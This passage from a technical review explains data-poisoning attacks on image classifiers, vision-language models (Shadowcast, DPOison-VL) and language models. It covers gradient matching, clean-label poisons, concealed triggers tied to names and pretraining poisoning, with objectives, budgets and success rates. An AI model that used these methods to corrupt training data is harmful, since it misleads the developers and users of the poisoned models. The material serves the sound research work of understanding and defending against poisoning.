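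The attacker needs a poison budget that grows with the group. Jagielski and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400 and found little difference in damage, but they set the number of poisons in proportion to the size of the group. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that, for linear models, label flipping gradually weakens as the group grows and is much less effective when the group is the entire population.

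According to *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), groups are about equally vulnerable when the classes overlap, but when the classes are well separated, a group's vulnerability depends more on where it lies relative to the rest of the data.

### From one image to every input

The attack of Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, keeps to clean labels and can take on targets of any width. It simulates a little of the victim's training. Starting from weights θ₀, the attacker takes two ordinary training steps on data that include the poisons:

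θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀), θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L(θ₁)

where L is the training loss. The attacker then measures the loss on the mislabelled target at θ₂. Because θ₂ depends on the poisons' pixels, the attacker can work out how to change those pixels so that the target's loss will be lower two steps later.

Poisons crafted on one network tend to work only for that network at that stage of training. Huang and colleagues therefore average the target's loss over 24 surrogate models, each at a different stage. Each model trains for one epoch between updates to the poisons, and restarts from new random weights when it finishes training. The poisons change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, plus a small colour shift. When victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% gave success rates of 40% to 90% for a single target image, depending on the network and the pair of classes.

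An attacker can widen the attack just by replacing the loss on one image with the loss on many. Huang and colleagues report that the method works for several targets at once and for indiscriminate attacks, which aim to make the model worse in general. But in their main experiments, they crafted each set of poisons for a single target image. Those poisons had a negligible effect on the model's overall accuracy, except at a budget of 10%.

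Huang and colleagues also found that an attack on a single target worked better when they crafted 5,000 poisons together and gave the victim a random 500 of them than when they crafted only 500 as a set. They suggest that a larger set may be easier to optimise. Crafting a larger set would help an attacker who posts images online and can't control which ones the victim collects.

MetaPoison is slow, however. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a dataset of over a million images, while gradient matching needs less than four hours. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a single target, gradient matching also had a higher success rate, 90% compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison.

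An attacker who is willing to change labels can substantially lower the model's accuracy across all inputs. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an attack that differentiates through the training run, which earlier researchers had considered infeasible for deep networks. The victim model trained for 12 epochs on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker could alter 1,000 of them, including their labels. The attack lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point.

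### A bird species from 20 photographs

Photographs of one bird species vary less than those of a whole class but more than those of a single car. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker 20 photographs of one species from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs labeled by species. The attacker crafted clean-label poisons by matching the mean gradient of those 20, and the researchers measured success on the remaining photographs of the species. The victims trained on CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 1% and ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale.

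On ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on 59.94% of the unseen photographs with the cosine objective and on 71.24% with an objective that also accounts for the size of the gradients. The other three networks were harder to attack, especially with the cosine objective alone. Including gradient size raised the success rate from 14.47% to 50.70% on a small convolutional network, from 47.45% to 61.72% on VGG11, and from 37.47% to 65.26% on MobileNet-V2.

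The ResNet-18 result with the cosine alone can be compared with Geiping and colleagues' experiment with 16 arbitrary images, which used the same network, objective and perturbation bound. The attacker in that experiment had four times the budget and succeeded on 18% of the images, all known in advance, while the attacker in the bird experiment succeeded on about 60% of photographs they had never seen. A gap this large is good evidence that similar variants can share poisons, although the experiments differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues retrained the surrogate model four times during crafting. Their bird photographs also came from a different collection than the training images, so the victim models may have classified them less confidently even without poisoning. The paper doesn't report how often unpoisoned models put the bird photographs in the adversarial class.

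Chen and colleagues also varied the poison budget and found that it affected success against the bird species more than success against a single car. One would expect this if photographs of different birds have less similar gradients than photographs of one car.

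## Matching the direction and size of gradients: objects photographed under new conditions

In the bird experiment, the objective that accounts for gradient size did better than the cosine alone on all four networks. Chen and colleagues designed that objective after testing ordinary gradient matching with a single known photograph of a car. They crafted the poisons with the cosine objective of Geiping and colleagues and tested the victim on photographs from different ranges of angles. The attack succeeded mainly in the ranges that included the known angle and mostly failed from other sides of the car.

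Their main experiments use the same training data, poison budget (1%) and perturbation bound (ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale) as the bird experiment, and the victim trains from scratch. The attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its random starting weights, and has ten photographs of the car. The researchers measure success on the remaining photographs, more than 90 per car.

### Why the length of a gradient matters

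The cosine between two gradients depends only on their directions. If all the poisons' gradients shrank to a hundredth of their length, the cosine objective would not change, but the poisons would have almost no influence on training. Chen and colleagues therefore also look at the Euclidean distance between the gradients, which depends on length as well as direction.

According to the paper's Proposition 1, if two poison gradients have the same cosine similarity with the target's gradient, the one closer to it in Euclidean distance lowers the loss more, both for the known target and for variants with similar gradients.

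We can check this with an example that has only two weights. Let the gradient of the mislabelled target be h = (10, 0), and let two poison gradients be (1.6, 1.2) and (4.8, 3.6). Both have a cosine of 0.8 with h. As before, one small training step of size η against a poison gradient G lowers the loss on a variant with gradient v by about η⟨v, G⟩. The table shows this decrease for the known target and two variants, and adds a third, longer poison gradient in the same direction as the first two.

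| Poison gradient | Length | Distance from h | Known target (10, 0) | Variant (8, −4) | Variant (2, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 8.5 | 16η | 8η | −4η |
| (4.8, 3.6) | 6 | 6.3 | 48η | 24η | −12η |
| (11.2, 8.4) | 14 | 8.5 | 112η | 56η | −28η |

The second poison gradient is three times as long as the first, so it has three times the effect on every variant. This helps the attacker whenever the effect is to lower the loss. If a variant's gradient is h + e, where h is the target's gradient, its inner product with the unit vector (0.8, 0.6) is 8 plus the inner product of e with that vector, which is at least 8 − ‖e‖. The second gradient therefore lowers the loss more than the first for every variant whose gradient is within 8 of the target's. The variant with gradient (2, −6) is at a distance of 10, and the longer gradient raises its loss more.

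The radius of 8 is the length of h times the cosine, so with a cosine of 0.4 it would be 4. Direction thus determines which variants the poisons can affect in the intended way, and length determines how strongly. An attacker who improved the length at the expense of the direction could lose the intended effect on some variants altogether.

In the example, the third gradient is as far from h as the first, but it lowers the target's loss seven times as much. At a cosine of 0.8, the distance is smallest when the poison gradient has a length of 8, and it grows again beyond that. A smaller distance therefore goes with a stronger effect only while the poisons' gradients are shorter than the length that minimises the distance. In practice they probably are, because a trained model already fits correctly labelled images well, so their gradients are small, whereas the loss on a mislabelled car is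 large.

The two poison gradients in the example also point in the same direction, which their equal cosines with h do not guarantee. If the second were (4.8, −3.6), its cosine with h would still be 0.8, but it would be certain to be more effective than the first only for variants whose gradients are within about 5.5 of the target's. For a variant with gradient (10, 7), at a distance of 7, the first, shorter gradient would be slightly more effective.

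This argument assumes a single training step, small enough for a first-order approximation to hold, and variants with gradients similar to the target's. Real training takes thousands of steps, and the clean images affect every one of them. The proposition gives a reason to try matching gradient length, but only experiments can show whether it helps.

### The combined objective and the crafting loop

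Let h now be the mean gradient of the known photographs, each with the adversarial class as its label, and let G be the mean gradient of the poisons. The simplest way to reward both direction and size is to add the two distances,

1 − ⟨h, G⟩ / ( ‖h‖ ‖G‖ ) + ‖h − G‖

The first part lies between 0 and 2, while the second depends on the scale of the gradients, so one can easily dominate the other unless the attacker weights them. The attacker can also multiply the two distances, which requires no weight because doubling either one leaves the ranking of candidate poisons unchanged.

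Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation*, arrived at the same kind of sum while working on dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images that should train a network almost as well. Jiang and colleagues argue that matching the angle is meaningless when either gradient is very short, since a step in the right direction then barely changes the weights. This gives the idea some independent support, though short gradients are a more serious problem in condensation, because the synthetic images are the network's entire training data and training stops when their gradient vanishes. In a poisoning attack, the clean images keep the network training, and the danger for the attacker is that they outweigh the poisons.

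Geiping and colleagues had noticed that matching gradients by squared Euclidean distance worked better than matching them by cosine similarity on small networks, especially thin ones. On such networks, the attacker may be able to bring the distance close to zero, which also makes the directions match. This is harder on larger networks. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures while crafting poisons for ResNet-18 and found that minimising the distance alone aligned the directions less well than the cosine objective did. Their combined objective aligned the directions about as well as the cosine objective and also reduced the distance.

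The second change is to retrain the surrogate model while crafting the poisons. In ordinary gradient matching, the attacker trains the surrogate on clean data and then keeps it fixed, but the victim's weights will have responded to the poisons. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), who built the backdoor attack *Sleeper Agent* on gradient matching, warned that the poisons can overfit to a cleanly trained model. They therefore paused the crafting after a set number of pixel adjustments, retrained the surrogate on the training set with the current poisons in it, and continued from its new weights. Chen and colleagues adopted this method. In their tests, more retrainings raised the success rate at first but eventually made little difference, while the amount of computation kept growing in proportion.

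Souri and colleagues also chose to alter the images with the largest gradients, reasoning that these have more influence on training, and found that this noticeably improved their attack. This earlier result suggested that the size of gradients matters, although they matched only the direction.

### Results on unseen views of the cars

The table gives the success rate on unseen photographs, in per cent. Each figure comes from ten randomly chosen pairs of a car and an adversarial class, with eight victim models for each pair.

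| Victim model | Feature collision | Cosine | Euclidean distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 47.75 | 30.38 | 75.43 | 76.48 |
| VGG11 | 15.40 | 75.15 | 77.30 | 84.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.00 | 82.40 | 87.29 | 90.13 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 45.93 | 67.03 | 68.09 | 81.87 |
| Average | 34.27 | 63.74 | 77.03 | 83.23 |

The combined objective beats the cosine objective by 19.49 percentage points on average, but the small network contributes more than half of that gain. Over the other three networks, the combined objective averages 85.5% and the cosine objective 74.9%, a gain of 10.6 points. This is still a large improvement, and a fairer estimate for the networks a developer would be likely to use. The poisons lowered the victims' overall accuracy by 0.3 points at most.

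In a control reported in an earlier version of the paper, models trained without poisons assigned at most 1.11% of the car photographs to the adversarial class, so the poisons caused nearly all the successes. The corresponding figure for the birds was 1.17%, which removes one of the doubts about that experiment.

The attacker appears to lose little by not having the exact photograph. Geiping and colleagues' attack on a single known CIFAR-10 image succeeded 90% of the time with the same architecture, budget and perturbation bound. The cosine objective reached 82.40% on unseen views, and the combined objective made up the difference. However, Chen and colleagues' attack benefited from retraining, and the cars may be easier targets than CIFAR-10 images.

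There are signs that the car photographs are easier targets. Feature collision succeeded on 28% of the unseen car photographs with ResNet-18, but never succeeded against that network in the benchmark mentioned earlier, which used known CIFAR-10 images and ε = 8. The looser bound must explain part of this, but an attack designed for frozen networks wouldn't normally be expected to do better on unseen photographs than on known ones. Aghakhani and colleagues had excluded six of the 20 cars because clean models recognised them poorly, whereas Chen and colleagues drew their cars at random, apparently from all 20.

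This kind of selection can matter a lot. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against three CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, and it succeeded in 22% of trials on a photograph that clean models had classified correctly almost throughout training, 90% on one they got right about two thirds of the time, and 99% on one they nearly always got wrong. Across the car photographs they tested, success rates had a standard deviation of 23 to 28 percentage points, depending on the adversarial class. If Chen and colleagues' ten pairs varied as much, each figure in the table would have a standard error of seven to nine points. The comparison between objectives is more reliable than the individual figures, because Chen and colleagues used the same ten random seeds for each objective.

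### Is it generalisation or just a stronger attack?

At least some of the combined objective's advantage is not specific to unseen photographs. Chen and colleagues also tested it on the benchmark with exact images and ε = 8. Against ResNet-18, it succeeded in 52% of trials, compared with 45% for the cosine objective.

Euclidean distance alone succeeded in only 19% of trials on the exact images, far behind the cosine, but for unseen photographs of the cars, it beat the cosine on every network. This would be expected if gradient length matters more when the attacker has to affect a whole neighbourhood of variants. The experiments also differ in ε and in the use of retraining, so the evidence is only suggestive.

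Retraining also helped against unseen views but hurt on the benchmark, where it cut the combined objective's average success rate over three networks from 38% to 23.67%. Chen and colleagues conclude that retraining suits attacks on varied targets but not attacks on one fixed image. They don't establish why the results differ, though overfitting to a clean surrogate ought to be a problem in both cases.

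The advantage of matching length also depends on the victim's training. In the main test, both the victim and the attacker used data augmentation (random flips and crops). When neither used it, the cosine objective fell from 82.40% to 39.26% on ResNet-18, while the combined objective reached 79.42% and Euclidean distance alone reached 81.17%. When only the attacker used it, and so guessed the victim's training wrongly, all three did badly. The combined objective reached 33.57%, more than 50 points below its result in the main test.

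### When the attacker has the wrong network

A wrong guess about the victim's architecture can hurt the attack just as much. The next table gives the success rate on unseen views when the attacker crafts the poisons on the network in the left-hand column and the victim trains the network in the top row. LeViT-384 is an image classifier that uses attention layers as well as convolutions.

| Surrogate model | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT-384 victim |
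|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13 | 40.78 | 17.18 | 10.10 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 60.68 | 81.87 | 30.60 | 15.70 |
| VGG11 | 80.17 | 74.42 | 84.44 | 61.09 |
| LeViT-384 | 32.89 | 14.03 | 57.32 | 81.97 |

ResNet-18, the usual choice in this literature, is the worst surrogate of the four. VGG11 is by far the best, averaging 71.89% on the other three networks. The cosine objective averages 51.31% with the same surrogate, so matching gradient length still helps when the attacked network differs from the surrogate.

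An attacker using ResNet-18 would lose between 49 and 80 points by not knowing the architecture, far more than the apparent loss from not knowing the photograph. The loss would be much smaller with VGG11, but the attacker would have to know in advance that it was the better choice. Chen and colleagues think similarity between architectures matters, and point out that poisons from VGG11 worked better on LeViT-384, which has four convolutional layers (61.09%), than on a version of the Swin Transformer with only one (41.03%). Similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because it is the same in both directions, while poisons from VGG11 succeeded on 80% of photographs against ResNet-18 and those from ResNet-18 succeeded on only 17% against VGG11.

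### More photographs and fewer poisons

With one known view, the cosine objective worked mainly around that view. With ten, it reached 82.40% over all the unseen photographs on ResNet-18.

Ten views cover much of the variation in photographs of these cars because only the angle changes. If the known views are evenly spaced around the car, as in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment, they show every side of it, so the attack only has to work at angles between them.

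The success rate fell as Chen and colleagues reduced the number of poisons, but they still considered it acceptable when poisons made up 0.2% of the training set, or 100 images. The success rate was more sensitive to the perturbation bound than to the number of poisons.

An average success rate at a small budget can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues attacked known photographs of dogs and compared those that clean models classify reliably with those they often get wrong. At a budget of 1%, the success rates were 96% for the reliably classified photographs and 99% for the others. At 0.25% the rates were 59% and 95%, and at 0.1% they were 26% and 66%. If the cars behave similarly, an attack with 100 poisons would still work on those that clean models often get wrong but fail on many of the others.

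Chen and colleagues' attack on a single car can also be compared with the backdoor of Souri and colleagues, which likewise has to work on images the attacker has never seen. With ResNet-18 and ε = 16, the backdoor succeeded on 85.27% of unseen images at a budget of 1%, 72.48% at 0.5%, 49.76% at 0.2% and 24.71% at 0.1%. At 1%, the attack on the car did about as well and didn't require anyone to touch the car, but the backdoor covers a whole class of images.

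### Why digital copies don't replace new photographs

An attacker with few photographs might try to make more of them on a computer, by cropping, flipping or recolouring the ones they have. Chen and colleagues tested this and found that it lowered the success rate. (The random crops and flips mentioned above are a separate matter, since the attacker applies those to the poisons and not to the photographs of the target.)

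Such copies might not help because a cropped picture of the front of a car, for example, contains no information about the back. That would explain why success doesn't rise, but success would fall only if the copies made the attacker's estimate of the target worse.

The earlier calculation for feature vectors can show how, if we apply it to gradients. There, a new photograph lay at an expected squared distance of σ²(1 + 1/m) from the mean of m known ones. Now add digital copies. Each copy inherits its original's deviation from the car's true average, so the term σ²/m does not shrink. If the editing also shifts the mean gradient by some amount b, because edited pictures look systematically different from real ones, the expected squared distance becomes

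σ²(1 + 1/m) + ‖b‖²

Under these assumptions, the copies cannot help the attacker and may weaken the attack. The poisons also have limited capacity, and any capacity used to match pictures no camera would take is wasted.

Digital editing could still help where it imitates a real change. A mirrored photograph of the left side of a car looks much like the right side, which would help an attacker who had only seen the left. Varying the brightness might offset the unusual lighting of a single photograph. So the result probably applies more to generic edits than to digital editing as a whole, and a realistic 3D model of the car could give different results.

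### New backgrounds, new lighting and larger images

Aghakhani and colleagues introduced averaging over known photographs to handle changes in lighting as well as angle. The rotating cars hardly test changes in lighting, because each car turns in front of the camera while its surroundings and lighting stay much the same.

Chen and colleagues therefore photographed household objects themselves, varying the background and lighting. With 20 known photographs per object, the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the unseen photographs. The average for the cars was much higher, at 83.23%, even though the attacker had only half as many known photographs. The objects also differ, so the new conditions may not explain the whole gap, but this experiment is the closest to a real attacker's situation.

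Physical conditions also matter in backdoor attacks. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, studies triggers that are natural objects in the scene, so the attacker does not need to edit the image file.

The advantage of the combined objective shrinks on harder data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it succeeded on 56.16% of unseen photographs, against 48.41% for the cosine objective, a gain of 7.75 points. For the full ImageNet, Chen and colleagues report only single trials, too few for a useful estimate of how often the attack would work.

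They also tried a much looser target. They used ClusterMatch to split each CIFAR-10 class into 50 clusters, crafted the poisons against training images from one cluster, and tested the victim on validation images from the same cluster. On ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on 29.34% of these images with the combined objective and 12.76% with the cosine objective. Matching length more than doubled the success rate, but the attack still failed on most images. The images in a cluster show different animals or vehicles, so their gradients probably have much less in common than those of one car seen from ten sides.

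## Vision-language models: new photographs and new questions

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in free text. An attacker who wants it to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden cannot foresee which photograph a user will upload or how the question will be worded. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on such models in which every poison has a truthful caption.

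These models usually have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors. A smaller network, the connector, converts those into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, note that developers who fine-tune such a model commonly freeze the encoder and train only the other two parts. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder therefore knows the victim's features in advance, as with the frozen classifiers of Shafahi and colleagues.

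### Truthful captions on altered photographs

To make a poison, the attacker starts with an ordinary photograph b of Biden. One model describes the picture, and a second rewrites the description so that it mentions Joe Biden by name. The attacker then looks for an altered image p that minimises

‖F(p) − F(t)‖, with no pixel of p more than ε away from b

where F is the image encoder and t is a photograph of Trump. This is feature collision with a fixed limit on the pixel changes, ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Each image took 86 seconds on average. A person who checks the finished pair sees Biden and a caption about Biden.

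If F(p) and F(t) were identical, the rest of the model would receive the same input for both pictures and would treat them alike whatever the question. Training on p with its truthful caption would have the same effect as training on the photograph of Trump with a caption about Biden. Real poisons only approximate this case, but it suggests why rewording a question might not protect the user. The poison changes what the model associates with the picture's features, and the language model can already interpret many wordings of the question "Who is this?"

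### A different photograph for each poison

Xu, Yao and colleagues collected more than 500 pictures of each subject from Google's image search and removed the unsuitable ones. They kept about 200 pictures of each subject for crafting poisons and another 200 of each target for testing. They paired the Biden and Trump photographs at random, so a set of 50 poisons could use up to 50 different photographs of Trump.

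In their car experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues aimed five poisons together at the average of the known views. Here the attacker aims each poison at one photograph, which should work better if the photographs of Trump form clusters, such as close portraits and distant shots at a podium. But the number of known photographs increases with the number of poisons, so the experiments don't separate the two effects. Aiming all 50 poisons at the same photograph would have shown how much the variety of photographs contributes.

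The test photographs are new files, but they came from the same searches as the known ones. News agencies often publish many pictures of one event, and the paper describes no check for near-duplicates between the two sets, so some test photographs may be almost the same as known ones. The targets can also be narrower than their names. For "junk food", the researchers searched only for hamburgers and for hamburgers with fries, so the results don't cover pizza or doughnuts.

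### Success on the new photographs

The main victim model was LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned for one epoch on 3,500 detailed picture descriptions plus the poisons. In two tasks the attacker wanted the model to mislabel what a picture showed, identifying Trump as Biden in one and a car's check-engine light as "low fuel" in the other. An answer counted as a success if it named the wrong subject and did not mention the right one.

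With 30 poisons, under 1% of the training data, the attack succeeded on over 60% of the unseen photographs. With 50 poisons, it succeeded on over 95% of the photographs of Trump and over 80% of those of the engine light. The paper gives no success rate for the known photographs, so we can't calculate how much the success rate falls when the attacker doesn't know the photograph. For Trump with 50 poisons, though, it can't fall by more than five percentage points, because the rate for known photographs can't exceed 100%.

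In the other two tasks, the attacker wanted the model to make a misleading argument, in one that junk food is nutritious and in the other that playing video games is good for children's physical health. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled whether each answer made the claim, and its labels matched those of human raters on 99% of the 270 answers they checked for each task. The video-game result must be corrected for its baseline, because a model trained only on clean data already made the claim for about half of the test pictures.

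The wrong answers contain details from the poisons' captions. One poisoned model responded to a photo of a hamburger and fries with text praising the fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Human raters found the poisoned model's answers about junk food slightly less relevant to the pictures than a clean model's answers, so an attentive user might notice that something was wrong.

These targets may have been favourable to the attacker, because the subjects in each pair (two American presidents, two dashboard lights) were already similar. In *MP-Nav*, Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) report that attacks of this kind can be weak or fail when the attacker pairs subjects at random, and that choosing similar subjects and more robust images makes Shadowcast stronger.

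### Reworded questions

The standard test questions, such as "Who is this person?", did not appear in the fine-tuning data. The poisons' texts were descriptions, so even in the main results the model had to carry the error over from describing a picture to answering a question about it. Xu, Yao and colleagues also tried three wordings for each task, and the attack remained effective with all of them.

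This is a fairly easy test of rewording, because the answer to all three versions is roughly the fact the attacker changed. A user might instead supply the correct name by asking when Trump gave the speech in the picture. The model could then follow either the text or the poisoned association, and the experiment does not show which.

### Other models and processed training images

An attacker who lacks the victim's encoder has to craft poisons with another one. When Xu, Yao and colleagues crafted poisons on InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and trained LLaVA-1.5 on them, attack success fell but generally remained substantial. Using more poisons raised success in every case except the junk-food task with poisons crafted on MiniGPT-v2.

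The Shadowcast researchers also processed the training images before the victim used them. Random resizing and cropping did not stop the attack in any task, and the attack became stronger when the attacker applied the same operations while crafting the poisoned images. JPEG compression stopped the attack in one of the four tasks, but the attack did better in all four when the attacker allowed for compression during crafting. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Shadowcast as effective under realistic augmentation and compression. That description leaves out the task in which compression stopped the attack.

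These tests measure whether the pixel changes in a poison survive processing. The researchers left the test photographs as they were, so the photographs vary only as ordinary pictures on the web do, and the tests don't show whether the model also errs on a blurred, cropped or badly lit photograph of the target.

### Poisoning through preferences

The best-documented newer attack works at a later stage of training. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poisoned the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each example contains a picture, a question, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training lowers the loss −log σ(βm), where

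m = log [ π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ] − log [ π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the frozen copy does.

Each poison pairs a slightly altered photograph of Biden with a correct preference for "Biden" over "Trump". The attacker measures the model's average *margin*, its score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, on 277 known photographs of Trump. The attacker then uses gradient matching to find pixel changes, again within 8 on the 0–255 scale, that make training on the poisons lower this margin. Unlike Shadowcast, this is multi-view crafting, because the attacker optimizes every poison for an objective averaged over the known photographs.

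The attacker crafts more poisons than the budget allows and keeps those with the highest score ψ, which estimates how much a small training step on a poison would lower the margin. Crafting uses only the cosine between gradients, but ψ is proportional to their inner product, so the selection also favors poisons with long gradients. Chen and colleagues had found that gradient length matters in their attack on cars.

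A condition from the paper shows how strong the selected poisons have to be. Let ψ_c and ψ_p be the average scores of the clean examples and the poisons, and let ρ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Under the paper's assumptions about smooth training, the average margin turns negative if

(ψ_c + ρψ_p) / (1 + ρ) > κ

where κ is a threshold that depends on the starting margin and the length of training. If the clean examples are neutral (ψ_c = 0) and ρ is 2%, the average poison needs a score of more than 51κ. The guarantee applies only to the average over the known photographs, so success on new ones remains a matter for experiment.

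The victim in the main comparison was Qwen3-VL-2B, trained on 12,283 clean preference pairs. A budget of 2% is about 246 poisons, and 5% is about 614. The table gives the percentage success rate on 200 unseen photographs per task.

| Poisons | Trump as Biden (2%) | Red car as blue (5%) | Red traffic light as green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, best poisons selected | 79.8 | 66.5 | 98.0 |
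| Gradient matching, random selection | 74.2 | 59.5 | 91.8 |
| Feature collision | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Random pixel changes | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Unaltered target photographs, preferences swapped | 83.8 | 64.0 | 98.5 |

Selection adds six or seven points, and the crafted pixel changes account for most of the effect. The poisons in the last row are openly false, so that attack is not clean-label, but the truthful poisons did about as well.

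Feature collision, the basis of Shadowcast, rarely succeeded. Jian and Yang suggest that this is because text answers make finer distinctions than class labels, but Shadowcast also had to change text answers. In the last row of the table, real photographs of Trump with the preferences swapped succeeded 83.8% of the time. A perfect collision would have the same effect if the encoder stays fixed, so the pixel changes probably didn't bring the features close enough on this newer model. Shadowcast's high success rates may therefore depend on the encoder it attacked.

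In this attack, the poisons already contain the question used in the main test. With two other wordings and a 5% budget, success on Trump's photographs varied by at most 8.5 points, so the exact wording matters little here too. The attack also works for persuasion, succeeding on 97% of unseen pictures in the junk-food task with a 2% budget.

Changing the model reduced the attack's success much more than changing the wording did. Jian and Yang crafted poisons on Qwen3-VL-2B and used them against three other models. Success rates were 12.5% to 20.5% for Trump, 15% to 18.5% for red cars and 41% to 59% for traffic lights. Two of the three models often refuse to identify people, which helps explain the low rates for Trump, but refusals don't explain the rate of only 16% on the third, a larger Qwen model.

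When the poison images were randomly resized or cropped, the attack still succeeded on about 90% of photographs of Trump at a 3% budget. With JPEG compression, the attack remained effective on photographs of Trump, but its success rate on red cars stayed low even at larger budgets.

### Which photographs, and who else

A success rate of 80% means that the model gives the right answer for one photograph in five. Neither paper reports which photographs those are, or whether the same ones resist the attack in every training run. The attacker can expect errors on most pictures of the target but can't count on one for any particular picture. That is enough to spread misinformation among many users, but much less useful to someone who has to get past one camera on one occasion.

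The side effects on similar people and objects are also uncertain. Xu, Yao and colleagues found that poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on two general benchmarks of questions about pictures, but a benchmark with few portraits would hardly show whether a model had begun to call other politicians Biden. Jian and Yang also tested unseen photographs of Biden, and the poisoned model identified 86.0% of them correctly, compared with 88.5% for a model trained without poisons. But this test includes only photographs of Biden, so a model that called every politician Biden would also do very well on it. The car task likewise checks blue cars but not green or white ones.

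Such errors are plausible because photographs of Trump share features such as a suit, a flag or a podium with many other pictures. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) shows that attackers can exploit concepts that natural images already contain. A fair test of precision would include photographs of other politicians at the same kinds of events.

These models can often name Trump and Biden even before any poisoning. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) deals instead with private individuals, who can use poisoning to protect themselves. A person alters their own photographs before posting them, so that if a stranger fine-tunes a model on those photographs, it can't recognise the person in other pictures. This goal is easier than Shadowcast's, because any failure to recognise the person is enough. The researchers collected about 25 images of each person and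 split them into training and test sets.

Miao and colleagues argue that perturbations designed for single images generally protect too little, because fine-tuning overcomes them. Their method pushes each photograph's features towards the opposite of their original direction. This is meant to shift the whole collection away from the unaltered photographs that users will later show the model, so that what the model learns from the protected photographs doesn't carry over to new ones.

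## Language models: requests in words the attacker did not use

In the vision-language experiments, rewording the question made little difference because the photograph still showed the target. For a text-only model, the user's words are the entire input. The known variants are then the sentences the attacker has while making the poisons, and the unseen variants are whatever users later type.

An attacker who cannot predict how a request will be worded has two options. One is to tie the poison to something the requests have in common, usually a name. People can write about a film in many ways, but most of them will mention its title. The other is to train the model on a few examples and rely on it to generalise to similar requests. This second option is necessary when the target is a type of request, such as asking for a poem, because those requests need not share any particular word.

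### Poisons tied to a name

The idea of using a name that people will type anyway goes back to *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). They mainly attacked a sentiment classifier, which labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The goal was to make it label negative sentences as positive whenever they mention "James Bond: No Time to Die".

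The crude method is to add negative sentences about the film to the training set with the label "positive". With 50 of these poisons, the attack succeeded on every test sentence, and it worked equally well for two other phrases. But a developer who noticed the errors could find the poisons by searching the data for the film's title. Wallace and colleagues therefore made poisons that share no word fragments with the title.

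They first wrote 50 negative sentences that mention the film. They then used these sentences as the known variants for multi-view crafting, searching for poisons that would lower the model's average loss on them with "positive" as the correct label. To estimate a poison's effect, they simulated one step of the victim's training, much as Huang and colleagues had simulated two steps for images. Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the search replaces one word fragment at a time until nothing of the title remains.

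The victim was a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 67,439 examples, so 50 poisons made up about 0.07% of the data. The concealed poisons succeeded on 49% of 100 new sentences about the film, so hiding the title roughly halved the attack's success rate. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Translation was harder to poison. Wallace and colleagues tried to make a German-to-English model translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee", and tested the attack on 36 new sentences. With more than 30 poisons that contained "iced coffee", it worked every time. With concealed poisons, which could still include the word "coffee", it took 150 to succeed more than 40% of the time. In a third experiment, 150 concealed poisons made a text generator write something negative about the iPhone in nearly 20% of samples. The prompt was always "Apple iPhone", so this experiment didn't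 test unseen wordings.

It isn't clear why the concealed poisons work. Many of them had feature vectors farther from the sentences about the film than ordinary training examples did, which is evidence against the obvious explanation, feature collision.

These attacks closely resemble backdoors, and Wallace and colleagues describe them as backdoors that ordinary users may activate. The film's title acts as the trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to insert it because people who write about the film type it themselves.

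This closeness also limits what the experiment can show about unseen variants. All 100 test sentences contained the full title, which the researchers had inserted into existing reviews, so only the words around it were new. The attack might well have failed on a review that said "the latest Bond film" instead. The paper doesn't test such rewording, which is the textual counterpart of photographing a car from a side the attacker had never seen.

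### Preferences planted during pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tied their poisons to pairs of names. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The attacker had written 0.1% of these tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning on clean conversations and preference data. In the *belief manipulation* attack, the attacker wanted the chatbot to favour one product over its competitor or to get a factual comparison wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer.

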